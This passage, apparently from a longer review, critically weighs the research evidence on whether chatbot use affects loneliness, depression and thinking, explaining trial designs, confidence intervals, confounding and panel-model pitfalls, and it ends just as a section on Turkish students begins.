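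The 296 students in Li's trial texted a supportive chatbot named Sam, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a one-sentence daily journal about what they had done. Loneliness fell by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Without the journal group, the 2% fall might have been mistaken for a small benefit of the chatbot. UBC Psychology states that the study does not show that chatbots make people lonelier, despite the headline in The Star.

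The percentages are a poor guide to the size of an effect, because a percentage change on a questionnaire depends on the number at which the scale starts. Suppose the average answer falls from 2.00 to 1.82 on a scale from 1 to 4, a drop of 9%. If researchers score the same answers from 0 to 3, as Guingrich and Graziano did with their loneliness scale, the average falls from 1.00 to 0.82, a drop of 18%. A standardised effect size would be the same on both scales.

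It is also unclear what made the fellow student more helpful than Sam. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the human pairs had briefly met face to face before texting. About a third of them exchanged contact details at the end. Students on the same campus can arrange to meet in person, so the trial compared a chatbot with a possible friend, not just with human conversation.

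De Freitas raises the face-to-face meeting as an objection to the trial, which is fair. De Freitas also says that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. This seems to be wrong, because Li told Hepburn that computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania had given Sam a memory so that students could continue those conversations.

Both British trials gave every participant a chatbot, so neither can show whether people would have been better off without one. Luettgau and colleagues compared advice about health, careers or relationships with a chat about hobbies, and Kirk and colleagues compared warm versions of a chatbot with cold ones. The advice trial supports the claim that talking through a personal problem with GPT-4o did no more for people than talking to it about hobbies. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's full title, which says that following AI advice "does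 not improve" people's well-being.

Kirk and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a second trial, in which 1,506 people had one conversation and then came back a month later. After adjusting for starting scores, they found that a month of political conversation was associated with slightly better emotional health than a single conversation, while a month of emotional conversation was not. They recruited both samples from the same pool but did not randomly assign people between the trials, so this comparison is observational. The result probably contains a misprint, since the paper gives the benefit of political conversation as 0.09 with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25, and the estimate should be near the middle of an interval of this kind.

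### When "no significant difference" means "don't know"

Guingrich and Graziano ran a careful trial. They registered their hypotheses in advance, checked time-stamped screenshots to confirm that people did their daily ten minutes, and kept 85% of participants to the end. They chose word games for the comparison group because the games also involve typing alone on a phone or computer. The trial's weakness is that they analysed only 155 people, 78 who used Replika and 77 who played the games.

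For a simple comparison of two groups, the 95% confidence interval extends on each side of the observed difference by about

1.96 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) standard deviations

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. With 78 and 77 people, this comes to 0.31. Even if the two groups had finished with identical average loneliness, the interval would run from −0.31 to +0.31. The true effect could be a reduction in loneliness as large as the benefits that researchers report for therapy chatbots, or an equally large increase.

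The French trial was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.06. Guingrich and Graziano's trial was too small to detect an increase in loneliness of that size, but such an increase is well within its interval, so the two results do not conflict.

A null result is evidence of no meaningful effect when its confidence interval excludes every effect big enough to matter. If we decide beforehand that a change of less than 0.1 standard deviations is too small to matter, the whole interval must fall between −0.1 and 0.1.

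- Guingrich and Graziano's interval extends well beyond 0.1 in both directions, so the trial can't settle the question.
- Li's trial had roughly 99 students in each group, which gives an interval of about 0.28 on either side. Sam may have been somewhat better or worse than the journal.
- Kirk and colleagues found a difference in emotional health of 0.00, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This is good evidence that, over a month, the warmer versions neither helped nor harmed the average person's emotional health by a meaningful amount compared with the colder ones.
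- Luettgau and colleagues' result at follow-up was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. It excludes a meaningful average difference between advice and hobby talk.

An interval as narrow as 0.05 on either side would require about 3,100 people per group under the simple formula. Kirk and colleagues achieved this with fewer because they adjusted for starting scores, which removes much of the variation between people that is unrelated to the chatbot.

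Claims of benefit can also rest on weak null results. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that a chatbot relieves loneliness about as well as another person does, based on the small experiment with YouTube, in which 54 people talked to the chatbot and 46 to a stranger. The drops in loneliness differed by only 0.3 points, but the published test statistics imply an interval for that difference of roughly 6 points in the chatbot's favour to 7 points in the stranger's. The chatbot's whole effect was only about 7 points, so a stranger might relieve loneliness twice as well as the chatbot or hardly at all. The experiment therefore can't support the conclusion that the two are "on par".

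Average effects can also hide people who get worse. Luettgau and colleagues used two-question screening tests for depression and anxiety to count how many people moved from the healthy range into the clinical range by the follow-up. About 6–8% did. Without a comparison group, this could have been mistaken for harm caused by taking a chatbot's advice. The rate was much the same among people who had talked about their hobbies, so it probably reflects ordinary changes over a few weeks.

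In the same trial, about three in four people said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and their wellbeing had improved more by the follow-up than that of people who hadn't. But the trial didn't randomly assign people to follow advice, so this difference doesn't show that following it helped. Someone with the energy to change a routine may have been about to feel better anyway. People who followed advice about their hobbies improved at least as much as those who followed personal advice, which suggests that the content of the personal advice was not the reason for the improvement.

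### Dwelling on personal problems

Across the large trials, people who talked to a chatbot about personal matters tended to end up feeling slightly worse than people who did something else. This result does not appear in the trials' headlines.

In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, wellbeing straight after the session was 0.09 standard deviations lower among people who had discussed a health, career or relationship problem than among those who had discussed hobbies. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned topics as well as versions of the chatbot, and a month of emotional conversations left people's emotional health 0.06 lower than a month of conversations about UK politics (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11). The French participants were told to make their daily conversations personal. The MIT–OpenAI trial found no significant effect of topic, but it was too small to detect differences like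 these reliably.

This suggests that the French result may have little to do with artificial intelligence. Asking people to think about their personal life every day may lead them to brood on it, whether they do so with a chatbot, in a diary or on a long walk. Louis Fréget, one of the French researchers, told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might prolong rumination and make someone less inclined to go out or call a friend.

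Displacement is the main rival explanation. The French participants ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family, as we'd expect if conversations with a chatbot replaced conversations with people. But loneliness may also make people withdraw, so these changes could be a result of the loneliness rather than its cause.

A trial could separate the two explanations by adding a group that writes about personal matters for the same number of minutes each day without a chatbot. The topic would be the cause if both groups became lonelier, and the chatbot would be the cause if only its users did. The French comparison group carried on as usual, so the existing data can't separate the two explanations. Li's journal task came closest to such a condition, but writing one sentence a day about what you did isn't much like brooding.

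### Therapy chatbots and the people who join trials

Results look more favourable in trials of chatbots built to treat depression and anxiety than in trials of general assistants. In the 2026 meta-analysis of 39 trials mentioned earlier, average benefits were around 0.3 standard deviations. If scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire have a standard deviation of 5 points, that is an improvement of about 1.5 points out of 27.

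But participants in most of these trials knew whether they had the chatbot. People who sign up for help and only get a place on a waiting list may feel let down, while people who get a new app may feel hopeful. Both feelings may affect their answers to a questionnaire, so the estimate of 0.3 is more likely to be too high than too low.

The trials that found harm were also unblinded. Participants in the French trial knew they were talking to a machine every day, and those who found that a little sad may have rated themselves lonelier as a result. Counts of meals eaten alone are less open to this bias than ratings of feelings, although they are also self-reported. If we discount the therapy trials because nobody was blinded, we have to discount the French trial too.

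Recruitment also explains some of the gap. Therapy trials usually recruit people with symptoms, who have room to improve. The average student in Li's trial rarely felt seriously isolated, according to Petrova, so a chatbot could do little to reduce their loneliness. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on that trial, told UBC Psychology that companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults.

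Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. That fits Dunn's suggestion, but a fall in loneliness over time does not confirm it. People tend to join such programmes when they feel especially lonely, and many would have felt better a few months later without any help. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and only a comparison group can account for it.

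De Freitas cites another trial, in which students who received a purpose-built wellness companion for six weeks became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who received nothing. Li also studied students and found no such benefit. The two trials used different chatbots, lengths and comparison conditions, so nobody can say which of these explains the conflicting results. To find out, researchers would have to vary one of them at a time within a single trial, for example by giving some students the wellness companion and others a general assistant for the same six weeks.

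Trial length is the easiest of these to fix. Researchers in Mexico ran a six-month trial of a therapy chatbot with 1,964 women. None of the loneliness trials in the table lasted longer than four weeks, and habits, friendships and dependence can take longer than that to change.

### Asking regular users to stop

Most of these trials gave chatbots to people who might never have chosen to use them in that way. Someone paid to talk to Replika for a study may react differently from someone who chose to download it. Researchers can avoid this problem by recruiting people who already use chatbots and randomly assigning some of them to stop.

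The design comes from research on social media. In the best-known recent example, economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 US election. These users' emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations compared with that of users who had stopped only briefly, a far smaller effect than one would expect from much of the public debate about Facebook.

Zhao and colleagues have now done this with AI assistants, comparing a fourteen-day break with a one-day break. The comparison group stopped for a day to make the two groups' experience more alike. If it had carried on as usual, only the fourteen-day group would have had to give something up, and some of that group might have dropped out at once.

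The fourteen-day group became less lonely and met more people face to face. Two weeks after they had gone back to AI, the difference in loneliness remained, with a coefficient of −0.16 compared with −0.10 at the end of the break. These figures don't show that the benefit grew, because the published *p* values imply intervals that overlap substantially, about −0.19 to −0.01 for the earlier figure and −0.3 to −0.03 for the later one.

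The benefit lasted after participants started using AI again, though we might expect it to disappear if AI use were directly making them lonely. It may have lasted because they had got back into the habit of asking colleagues and friends for help, because they used AI less than before the break, or because they could guess what the researchers hoped to find. The result is even more surprising because most of them used AI mainly for work, as Dolan (2026) notes in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*.

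The trial was also small for the effect it was meant to detect. Researchers need about 8,700 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect like Facebook's 0.06, or about 3,100 if final scores correlate at 0.8 with starting scores and the analysis adjusts for them. In a smaller trial, the estimate of such an effect reaches significance only when chance has exaggerated it. The first published estimate from a new design therefore often shrinks when someone repeats the experiment with more people.

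We can't infer from these results what would happen to people who rely on companion chatbots. Giving up a companion may make them feel worse at first, and may not help them later. De Freitas describes a study of Reddit posts written before and after Replika's maker removed its erotic roleplay feature. Users' posts contained more sadness and more signs of poor mental health after the removal. A two-week trial with such users might measure little except the distress of separation, so researchers would need to follow them for months and have help ready for anyone who became seriously unwell.

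The people of most concern, especially those who cannot imagine a fortnight without their chatbot, are also the least likely to volunteer to give it up, even for payment. Researchers could make taking part easier by asking these users to halve their daily time instead of stopping. They could also report how many people refused and how heavily those people used the chatbot. If nearly all the heaviest users refused, the average effect would describe only people who found it fairly easy to stop.

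## What surveys and studies over time can show

Few trials so far have asked regular users to give up their chatbots, and those have been short, so most evidence about people who chose to use chatbots comes from surveys. In many of these surveys, people who use chatbots for company are lonelier or less happy than people who don't.

### One-off surveys of companion users

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. People who gave companionship as their main reason had lower wellbeing than those who gave another main reason, such as entertainment (β = −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). β is a regression coefficient in standard deviations, so the gap appears to be about half a standard deviation, which is large for this subject.

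As in the Hamburg survey, this gap could equally well reflect harm from the chatbot, reverse causation, or a confounder such as a long illness. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close friends and relatives more often named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, which fits reverse causation but doesn't rule out the other explanations. The wellbeing questionnaire also included items on loneliness, social support and belonging, so people with few friends would tend to score lower on it regardless of their chatbot use.

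The survey's result also depends on who counts as a companion user. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for use, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their chatbot. Among the 237 people who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that software classified as companionship. People whose overall use of Character.AI was more intensive reported higher wellbeing. A journalist could therefore use the same survey to report either that heavy users are happier or that companion users are unhappier.

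The Stanford HAI headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) went further than the data. The study was a one-off survey, which can't show that anything worsened. On vulnerable users, Zhang and colleagues found that people with small social networks had lower wellbeing, but found no evidence that using a chatbot for companionship made this link stronger or weaker.

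Surveys of other groups have found different results. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. Those who used AI for company were less lonely, but those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese survey in which users of AI companions had higher wellbeing, especially if they were lonely. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, studied 467 people who used chatbots socially. People with deeper bonds felt much more cared for and connected, but the depth of the bond was only weakly related to loneliness.

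*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, shows why small correlations should be interpreted cautiously. How often students used generative AI was unrelated to their depressive symptoms (β = −0.016). Students who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms (β = 0.039), but so did students who used it for writing (β = 0.060) or programming (β = 0.057). Few people suspect that programming with a chatbot causes depression. A heavy workload could explain that link, and a similarly ordinary factor could explain the one for companionship.

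### The US depression survey

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and more varied sample of 20,847 adults, who answered an online survey in April and May 2025. About 10% used AI at least once a day. The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9 and adjusted for age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and type of area.

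On a depression scale of 0 to 27, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.62). People who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than never-users (0.35 to 1.37). One point on this scale is about 0.15 standard deviations. If more AI use meant more depression, we would expect the heaviest users to score highest. They didn't, but the two intervals overlap too much to tell whether the groups differ. Personal use was linked to depression, while use for work or school was not. This is consistent with personal conversations causing harm or with depressed people turning to AI for help.

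The best-known figure from the study is an odds ratio of 1.29 (1.15 to 1.46) for at least moderate depression, meaning a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more. Odds are the number of people with a condition divided by the number without it. Many readers will take "30% greater odds" to mean "30% more likely", but the two are close only when the condition is rare. Here, 32.0% of daily users and 25.9% of everyone else scored 10 or more. We can convert an odds ratio into a risk ratio, which compares probabilities:

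risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − *p* + *p* × odds ratio)

where *p* is the risk in the comparison group. With a *p* of 0.259, the risk ratio is about 1.20. Daily users were therefore about 20% more likely to reach the threshold.

The association was strongest at ages 45 to 64 (odds ratio 1.54) and not significant at ages 18 to 24. The abstract is therefore also misleading in describing it as particularly strong among younger users. The youngest group included only 214 daily users, so the study could easily have missed a link there.

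Perlis and colleagues checked whether social media use could account for their result, and adjusting for it made no difference. But their measure of social media use may have been faulty, in which case the adjustment would have achieved little. In their data, the correlation between AI use and social media use was 0.00, and only about 20% of people used social media daily, which seems low for American adults.

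### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Researchers can't adjust for something they didn't measure, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain their result. The E-value is the minimum strength that a hidden confounder would need in its links with *both* AI use and depression, beyond the factors already adjusted for, to explain away the result completely. For a risk ratio *RR* above 1,

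E-value = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

If a study finds that chatbot users are 1.3 times as likely as non-users to have depression, an unmeasured confounder could explain the whole association only if it were about 1.9 times as common among users and made depression about 1.9 times as likely. This threshold, called the E-value, is 1.3 + √(1.3 × 0.3). A confounder with a weaker link to either chatbot use or depression would need a stronger link to the other.

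The risk ratio of 1.20 from the US survey has an E-value of about 1.7. The E-value for the confidence limit nearest to no effect is about 1.45, so a confounder of that strength could make the result statistically non-significant.

Past depression is an obvious candidate, and Perlis and colleagues say they couldn't rule out the influence of earlier psychiatric diagnoses. Suppose that people who have been depressed before are four times as likely to be depressed now, and that 31% of daily users and 20% of everyone else have been depressed before (these percentages are invented but plausible). Then daily users would be (1 + 3 × 0.31) / (1 + 3 × 0.20), or 1.2, times as likely to be depressed even if AI had no effect on anyone.

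A bigger gap takes a stronger confounder to explain it away. A standard conversion turns the half-standard-deviation gap among Character.AI users into a risk ratio of about 1.5, with an E-value of about 2.5. But E-values account only for confounders. If depression leads people to use ChatGPT, that alone can produce a risk ratio of any size.

### The cross-lagged model, step by step

Panel studies question the same people more than once, for example about their loneliness and chatbot use in January and again in May. Researchers usually analyse these studies with the cross-lagged panel model. It tests separately whether chatbot use in January predicts loneliness in May (possible harm) and whether loneliness in January predicts chatbot use in May (possible reverse causation).

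Researchers first predict each person's loneliness in May from their loneliness in January. Lonely people mostly stay lonely, so January's loneliness predicts much of May's. Researchers then check whether adding January's chatbot use improves the prediction. If two women were equally lonely in January and the one who talked to a chatbot every night is lonelier in May, that is some evidence of a link between use and later loneliness.

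The researchers then do the same in the other direction, predicting May's chatbot use from January's use and January's loneliness. In symbols,

later loneliness = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier use

later use = *c* × earlier use + *d* × earlier loneliness

The cross-lagged links are *b* and *d*. If chatbot use makes people lonelier, *b* should be positive, and if lonely people seek out chatbots, *d* should be positive. Both can be positive at once, which would suggest that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other.

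### When differences between people pass for changes

A well-known flaw of the model is that chatbot use can help predict later loneliness without causing it. Each person has a usual level of loneliness, which the score in any one month measures only roughly. A woman who is usually lonely may report little loneliness in January because her sister is staying with her. If lonely people generally use chatbots more, her heavy chatbot use is further evidence of her usual level and will help predict her loneliness in May, after her sister has gone home.

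We can work out how large this false link would be. Suppose nobody's chatbot use affects their loneliness or the reverse, and people simply vary around their usual levels. Then

false link = *r* × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between use and loneliness and *s* is the correlation between earlier and later scores on the outcome. If *r* is 0.28 and *s* is 0.7, the false link is about 0.09. That is as large as many of the links researchers publish. The formula also shows that the false link is larger when the outcome is less stable, so an ordinary cross-lagged model can produce a one-way arrow just because one questionnaire is noisier than the other.

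A newer version of the cross-lagged panel model, the random-intercept model, estimates each person's usual levels of chatbot use and loneliness and analyses departures from them. It tests whether people are lonelier than usual after using a chatbot more than they usually do. This requires at least three rounds of questionnaires, because two aren't enough to distinguish a person's usual level from a temporary change.

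### Panels that conflict

Results differ across four panel studies. *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) followed Chinese adolescents, and *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn) followed adults. In September 2026, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues) reported on Character.AI users after a year, and in November, Suh and colleagues reported on problematic use.

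| Study | People and timing | Does distress predict later use? | Does use predict later distress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 3,843 adolescents, two rounds in one year | Yes, depression predicted dependence on AI (β = 0.104) | Not significantly (β = 0.018) |
| Folk and Dunn, one question on isolation | 2,149 adults, four rounds over 12 months | Yes | Yes |
| Folk and Dunn, broader measure of connection | The same adults | Yes | Not significantly |
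| Zhang and colleagues | 439 Character.AI users, two rounds about 12 months apart | Not a main question | No significant direct link with wellbeing (β from −0.03 to −0.04) |
| Suh and colleagues | 114 adults, final survey a year after the motives survey | Motives such as escape predicted problematic use | Not a main question |

#### Adolescents and voice assistants

Huang and colleagues found that dependence didn't predict later depression, and their estimate is fairly precise. The published *p* value implies a confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.045, which excludes anything more than a small effect by their own criteria. But they had only two survey rounds, so they couldn't separate changes within adolescents from differences between them. The link they found from earlier depression to later dependence was 0.104, about the size of the false link calculated above.

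The study may also have little to do with chatbots. The researchers date their two rounds to the spring and autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT came out at the end of that November. But the definition of AI they report giving participants mentions ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot that came out in 2023, so either the dates or the printed wording must be wrong. The definition starts with voice assistants such as Siri. If the dates are right, these adolescents were mostly reporting on voice assistants used for tasks like setting alarms and playing songs.

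Reviewers still use the study as evidence about chatbots. Diel and colleagues describe its outcome as dependence on chatbots built on language models. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, cites it as evidence on a question where studies over time are "especially limited".

#### Adults over a year

Folk and Dunn's panel is better suited to the question. Every four months, they asked people how often they had used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that between 26% and 30% had done so in each round.

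Folk and Dunn found that chatbot use predicted later isolation but not a later loss of social connection. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is part of a person's stable self-image and so is harder to shift in a few months. This is plausible, but an ordinary cross-lagged model would also produce the largest false links for unstable measures, so readers should check whether an analysis of this kind used random intercepts. Folk and Dunn had enough survey rounds to use them.

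The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions. In its coverage of the panel, the Star told readers that the answer to whether chatbots make people less lonely was "a pretty clear no". Dunn herself says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help people who are severely lonely.

#### Character.AI users a year later

The subtitle of Zhang and colleagues' panel study states that sustained AI companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction". They surveyed 1,182 people at the start and 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their wellbeing a year later (β = −0.03). The *p* value implies an interval from roughly −0.12 to 0.06, so the result is consistent with either a modest harm or a small benefit.

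The study did find an indirect link. Intensive users tended to remain intensive users, and people who were intensive users at follow-up had lower wellbeing at follow-up. Multiplying the two steps gives an indirect link of −0.03 (*p* = 0.025). But the second step compares two answers from the same questionnaire on the same day, so it has the same limits as a one-off survey. People may have been using Character.AI heavily that month because they were already unhappy.

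The part about human interaction has the same problem, since the researchers measured time spent with other people only at follow-up. The published coefficients also don't support the abstract's statement that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the links with wellbeing. For intensity, the link through in-person interaction was −0.02, and the link that remained after accounting for it was −0.06. The remaining link wasn't significant (*p* = 0.074), but it was more than twice as large as the link through in-person interaction.

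#### Early signs of problematic use

Suh and colleagues followed up with participants from a five-week experiment in summer 2024, in which some had used a chatbot every day for social and emotional purposes. The experiment found no measurable rise in dependence. When it ended, participants rated four motives for using AI: escape, company, entertainment and practical help. A year later, 114 of them completed the problematic-use questionnaire, and those who had rated any of the four motives more highly scored higher on it.

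This result is useful for forecasting, but it can't show that a problem developed, because the researchers measured problematic use only once, in the final survey. People with strong motives may have had the same problem a year earlier. The researchers attribute most of the association between motives and problematic use to people using AI for emotional purposes, which they also measured only in the final survey. Emotional use and problematic use had a correlation of 0.69 among 114 people (95% confidence interval about 0.58 to 0.78), though overlapping questionnaire items probably inflate it.

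Huang and colleagues had studied the same four motives and found that only escape and company, not practical use, predicted later dependence. The two studies differ in age, country, technology and outcome, and Huang and colleagues controlled for earlier dependence, which may be why fewer motives were predictive.

Another panel study, *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, surveyed students three times and found an indirect link from dependence on AI to less anxiety later, which doesn't fit a simple account of harm.

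### Pooling the studies

According to Diel and colleagues, a meta-analysis of 21 papers by Dong and colleagues found positive effects in both directions between chatbot use and loneliness. But a one-off survey can't support a claim about either direction, because the correlation is the same whichever variable comes first. Evidence that chatbot use and loneliness reinforce each other has to come from panel studies and experiments, and there are few of them.

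Pooling also reduces only the errors that differ from study to study. If poor health makes people both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots in all 21 samples, the combined estimate will be very precise but still wrong about cause and effect.

Research on older media suggests that links between media use and psychological problems are weaker when researchers account for earlier measurements. Fam and Männikkö (2025) pooled longitudinal studies of loneliness and problematic media use. Using regression coefficients, they found a weaker relationship between the two over time than earlier reviews had found using plain correlations.

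### What a well-made panel can establish

Unlike a one-off survey, a panel study with at least three rounds, the same measures each time and a random-intercept analysis can show whether a rise in someone's chatbot use tends to come before a rise in their loneliness. It can also rule out confounders that stay the same, such as a shy temperament or an unhappy childhood, even if nobody measured them, provided their influence stays constant too.

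The gap between survey rounds limits which effects researchers can detect. De Freitas and colleagues found that the relief from a chat had gone by the next day. A panel with rounds four months apart would miss that relief, as well as a harm that lasts a week.

Dropout is the other practical weakness. Only 979 of Folk and Dunn's 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their original sample. This could hide or exaggerate a harm, depending on who stopped answering. Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the missing people that nobody can fully check.

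Even if no one drops out, a panel study can't rule out that some other event changed both chatbot use and mood. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of Reddit posts as one of the first "causal, long-term examinations" of AI companions. Posts by Replika users contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than posts by comparison groups. The researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to one during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. Such events could explain both the chatbot use and the sadder posts. Comparing people's posts with their own earlier ones doesn't rule this out, because the earlier posts were written before the event.

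Folk and Dunn tried to deal with this by asking about major events such as break-ups and moves. But researchers can adjust only for the events they ask about, and a yes-or-no answer about a break-up doesn't record how much it upset someone.

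## Judging claims about thinking, memory and learning

Claims that chatbots weaken the mind should be easier to check than claims about loneliness, because researchers can test thinking by setting a problem and marking the answer instead of having to ask people how they feel. But "AI is making us stupid" can mean at least three different things, and writers often use evidence for the mildest to support the most alarming.

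### Three claims about ability

The mildest claim is that people who hand a task to a chatbot do worse when they later have to do it alone. Researchers can test this in less than an hour by randomly assigning people to work with or without a chatbot, then taking the chatbot away and giving everyone the same task.

A more serious claim is that people never learn a skill because a chatbot did the practice for them. To check this, researchers need learners who don't yet have the skill, and must test them without help on new problems, preferably weeks later. People can do well minutes after a lesson and remember little of it a month later. The comparison group should study the way learners would without a chatbot, such as with a textbook.

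The most serious claim is that people lose a general ability, such as following an argument or concentrating on a long text. To support this claim, researchers would have to test people before they came to rely on chatbots and again months or years later, and compare them with similar people who relied on chatbots less. They would also have to use tasks that nobody had delegated to a chatbot, because people can get worse at a task they no longer practice without losing a general ability. For example, a person who hasn't done long division since school will be slow at it but may reason as well as ever.

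### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

People often cite one small experiment as proof of lasting mental decline. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people from five universities around Boston to write essays on questions from a US college entrance test, with 20 minutes for each. They randomly assigned 18 to use ChatGPT, 18 to use websites and a search engine without AI answers, and 18 to use no tools. Everyone wrote three essays this way over four months.

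Participants wore a 32-electrode headset that recorded electrical activity at the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). The team estimated how strongly the signal at each electrode influenced the signals at the others, and called this connectivity. Overall, connectivity was strongest in people who used no tools and weakest in people who used ChatGPT.

This finding describes brain activity while people used the tool, so it doesn't show that the tool caused lasting harm. The blogger thebsdetector points out in *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints* that ChatGPT users probably spent more time reading and editing while the others typed, which could change the signals by itself. More connectivity also isn't always better. Kosmyna explains in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, reprinted from Nature, that it can be a sign of deeper engagement,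 inefficient thinking or mental overload.

The best-known result on memory comes from the first session, when the researchers asked people to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. None of the 18 ChatGPT users quoted correctly, compared with 15 of the search engine users and 16 of the people without tools. But nobody had expected the question. In the second session, when people knew what to expect, 14 of the 18 ChatGPT users quoted correctly, compared with 16 in each of the other groups. In the third session, 12 ChatGPT users did, and the other groups again had 16 each. Chance could easily produce the gaps in these two later sessions between groups of 18 (*p* is about 0.7 for the second session and 0.2 for the third). The paper nevertheless describes correct quoting as "universally low" among ChatGPT users.

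Someone who can't recite a sentence that ChatGPT wrote may have nothing wrong with their memory. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that understanding an essay matters more than reciting it. Kosmyna's team asked participants to summarise their arguments but didn't report the results.

### Nine people in each group

The evidence for a lasting effect comes from an optional fourth session. Eighteen people returned, nine from the ChatGPT group and nine from the group without tools, and the two groups swapped conditions. They chose from topics they had already written about.

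When the former ChatGPT users wrote unaided, their connectivity was weaker than the unaided group's had been by its second and third essays. Kosmyna and colleagues call this a sign of "cognitive debt", meaning that saving effort now reduces critical inquiry and creativity later. But the unaided group's connectivity had risen with practice, and the former ChatGPT users were writing their first unaided essay of the study. Their connectivity was higher than the unaided group's on its own first essay, which is a fairer comparison. The result therefore fits a lack of practice at least as well as a loss of ability.

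The repeated topics are another problem. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, said in the Scientific American reprint that rewriting an old essay may use different mental resources than writing a new one. He also noted that connectivity rose when people who had worked unaided switched to ChatGPT, the opposite of what one might expect.

The quoting results from this session contradict each other. According to the paper's discussion, only one of the nine former ChatGPT users quoted correctly, compared with seven of the nine people in the other group. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap, even in groups this small (*p* is about 0.015). But Stanković and colleagues noticed that an earlier passage in the paper reports higher accuracy for the former ChatGPT users. The result is not usable as evidence in either direction until the team that ran the study explains which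 passage is right.

Stanković and colleagues also calculate that a study like Kosmyna's needs about 159 participants to detect medium-sized effects reliably. Kosmyna's team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests at a time on pairs of electrodes. If nothing differed between the groups, that many tests would still produce about 50 false positives, and the team didn't explain clearly how they corrected for this.

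Much of the press coverage left out these limits. The Washington Post's *Is Artificial Intelligence rewiring our minds?* describes viral headlines about AI making people stupid and lazy. Time reported that chatbots could harm learning, "especially for younger users", although every participant was an adult.

In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked journalists not to use words such as "dumb", "brain rot" and "harm", which they said weren't in the paper. Their complaint is fair, but the paper's own abstract reported "a likely decrease in learning skills". Kosmyna also told Time that she had published before peer review because she feared a policymaker would introduce "GPT kindergarten". The abstract on the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website is milder. It describes the study as preliminary and gives the aim of exploring "any potential changes in learning skills".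 No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment.

### Experiments that took the chatbot away

Three other papers provide better evidence. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers learning to use unfamiliar software. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports two experiments besides the one on fractions described at the start. In all of these studies, everyone took the final test without AI.

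| Experiment | Comparison condition | Result on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Textbook and notes | Grades 17% lower after using the chatbot |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutoring chatbot | Textbook and notes | No significant difference |
| Shen and Tamkin | Writing the code without AI | 50% with AI, 67% without |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | No help | 57% with AI, 74% without |
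| Liu and colleagues, fractions repeated | Worked solutions to three earlier problems | 71% with AI, 77% without |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | General tips on taking tests | 76% with AI, 89% without |

The number 17 refers to two different measures here. Bastani and colleagues found a relative fall of 17%, so a student who would have scored 50 would get about 41. The programmers and the first fractions group scored 17 percentage points lower, a relative fall of 25% for the programmers and 23% for the fractions group.

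#### Turkish students

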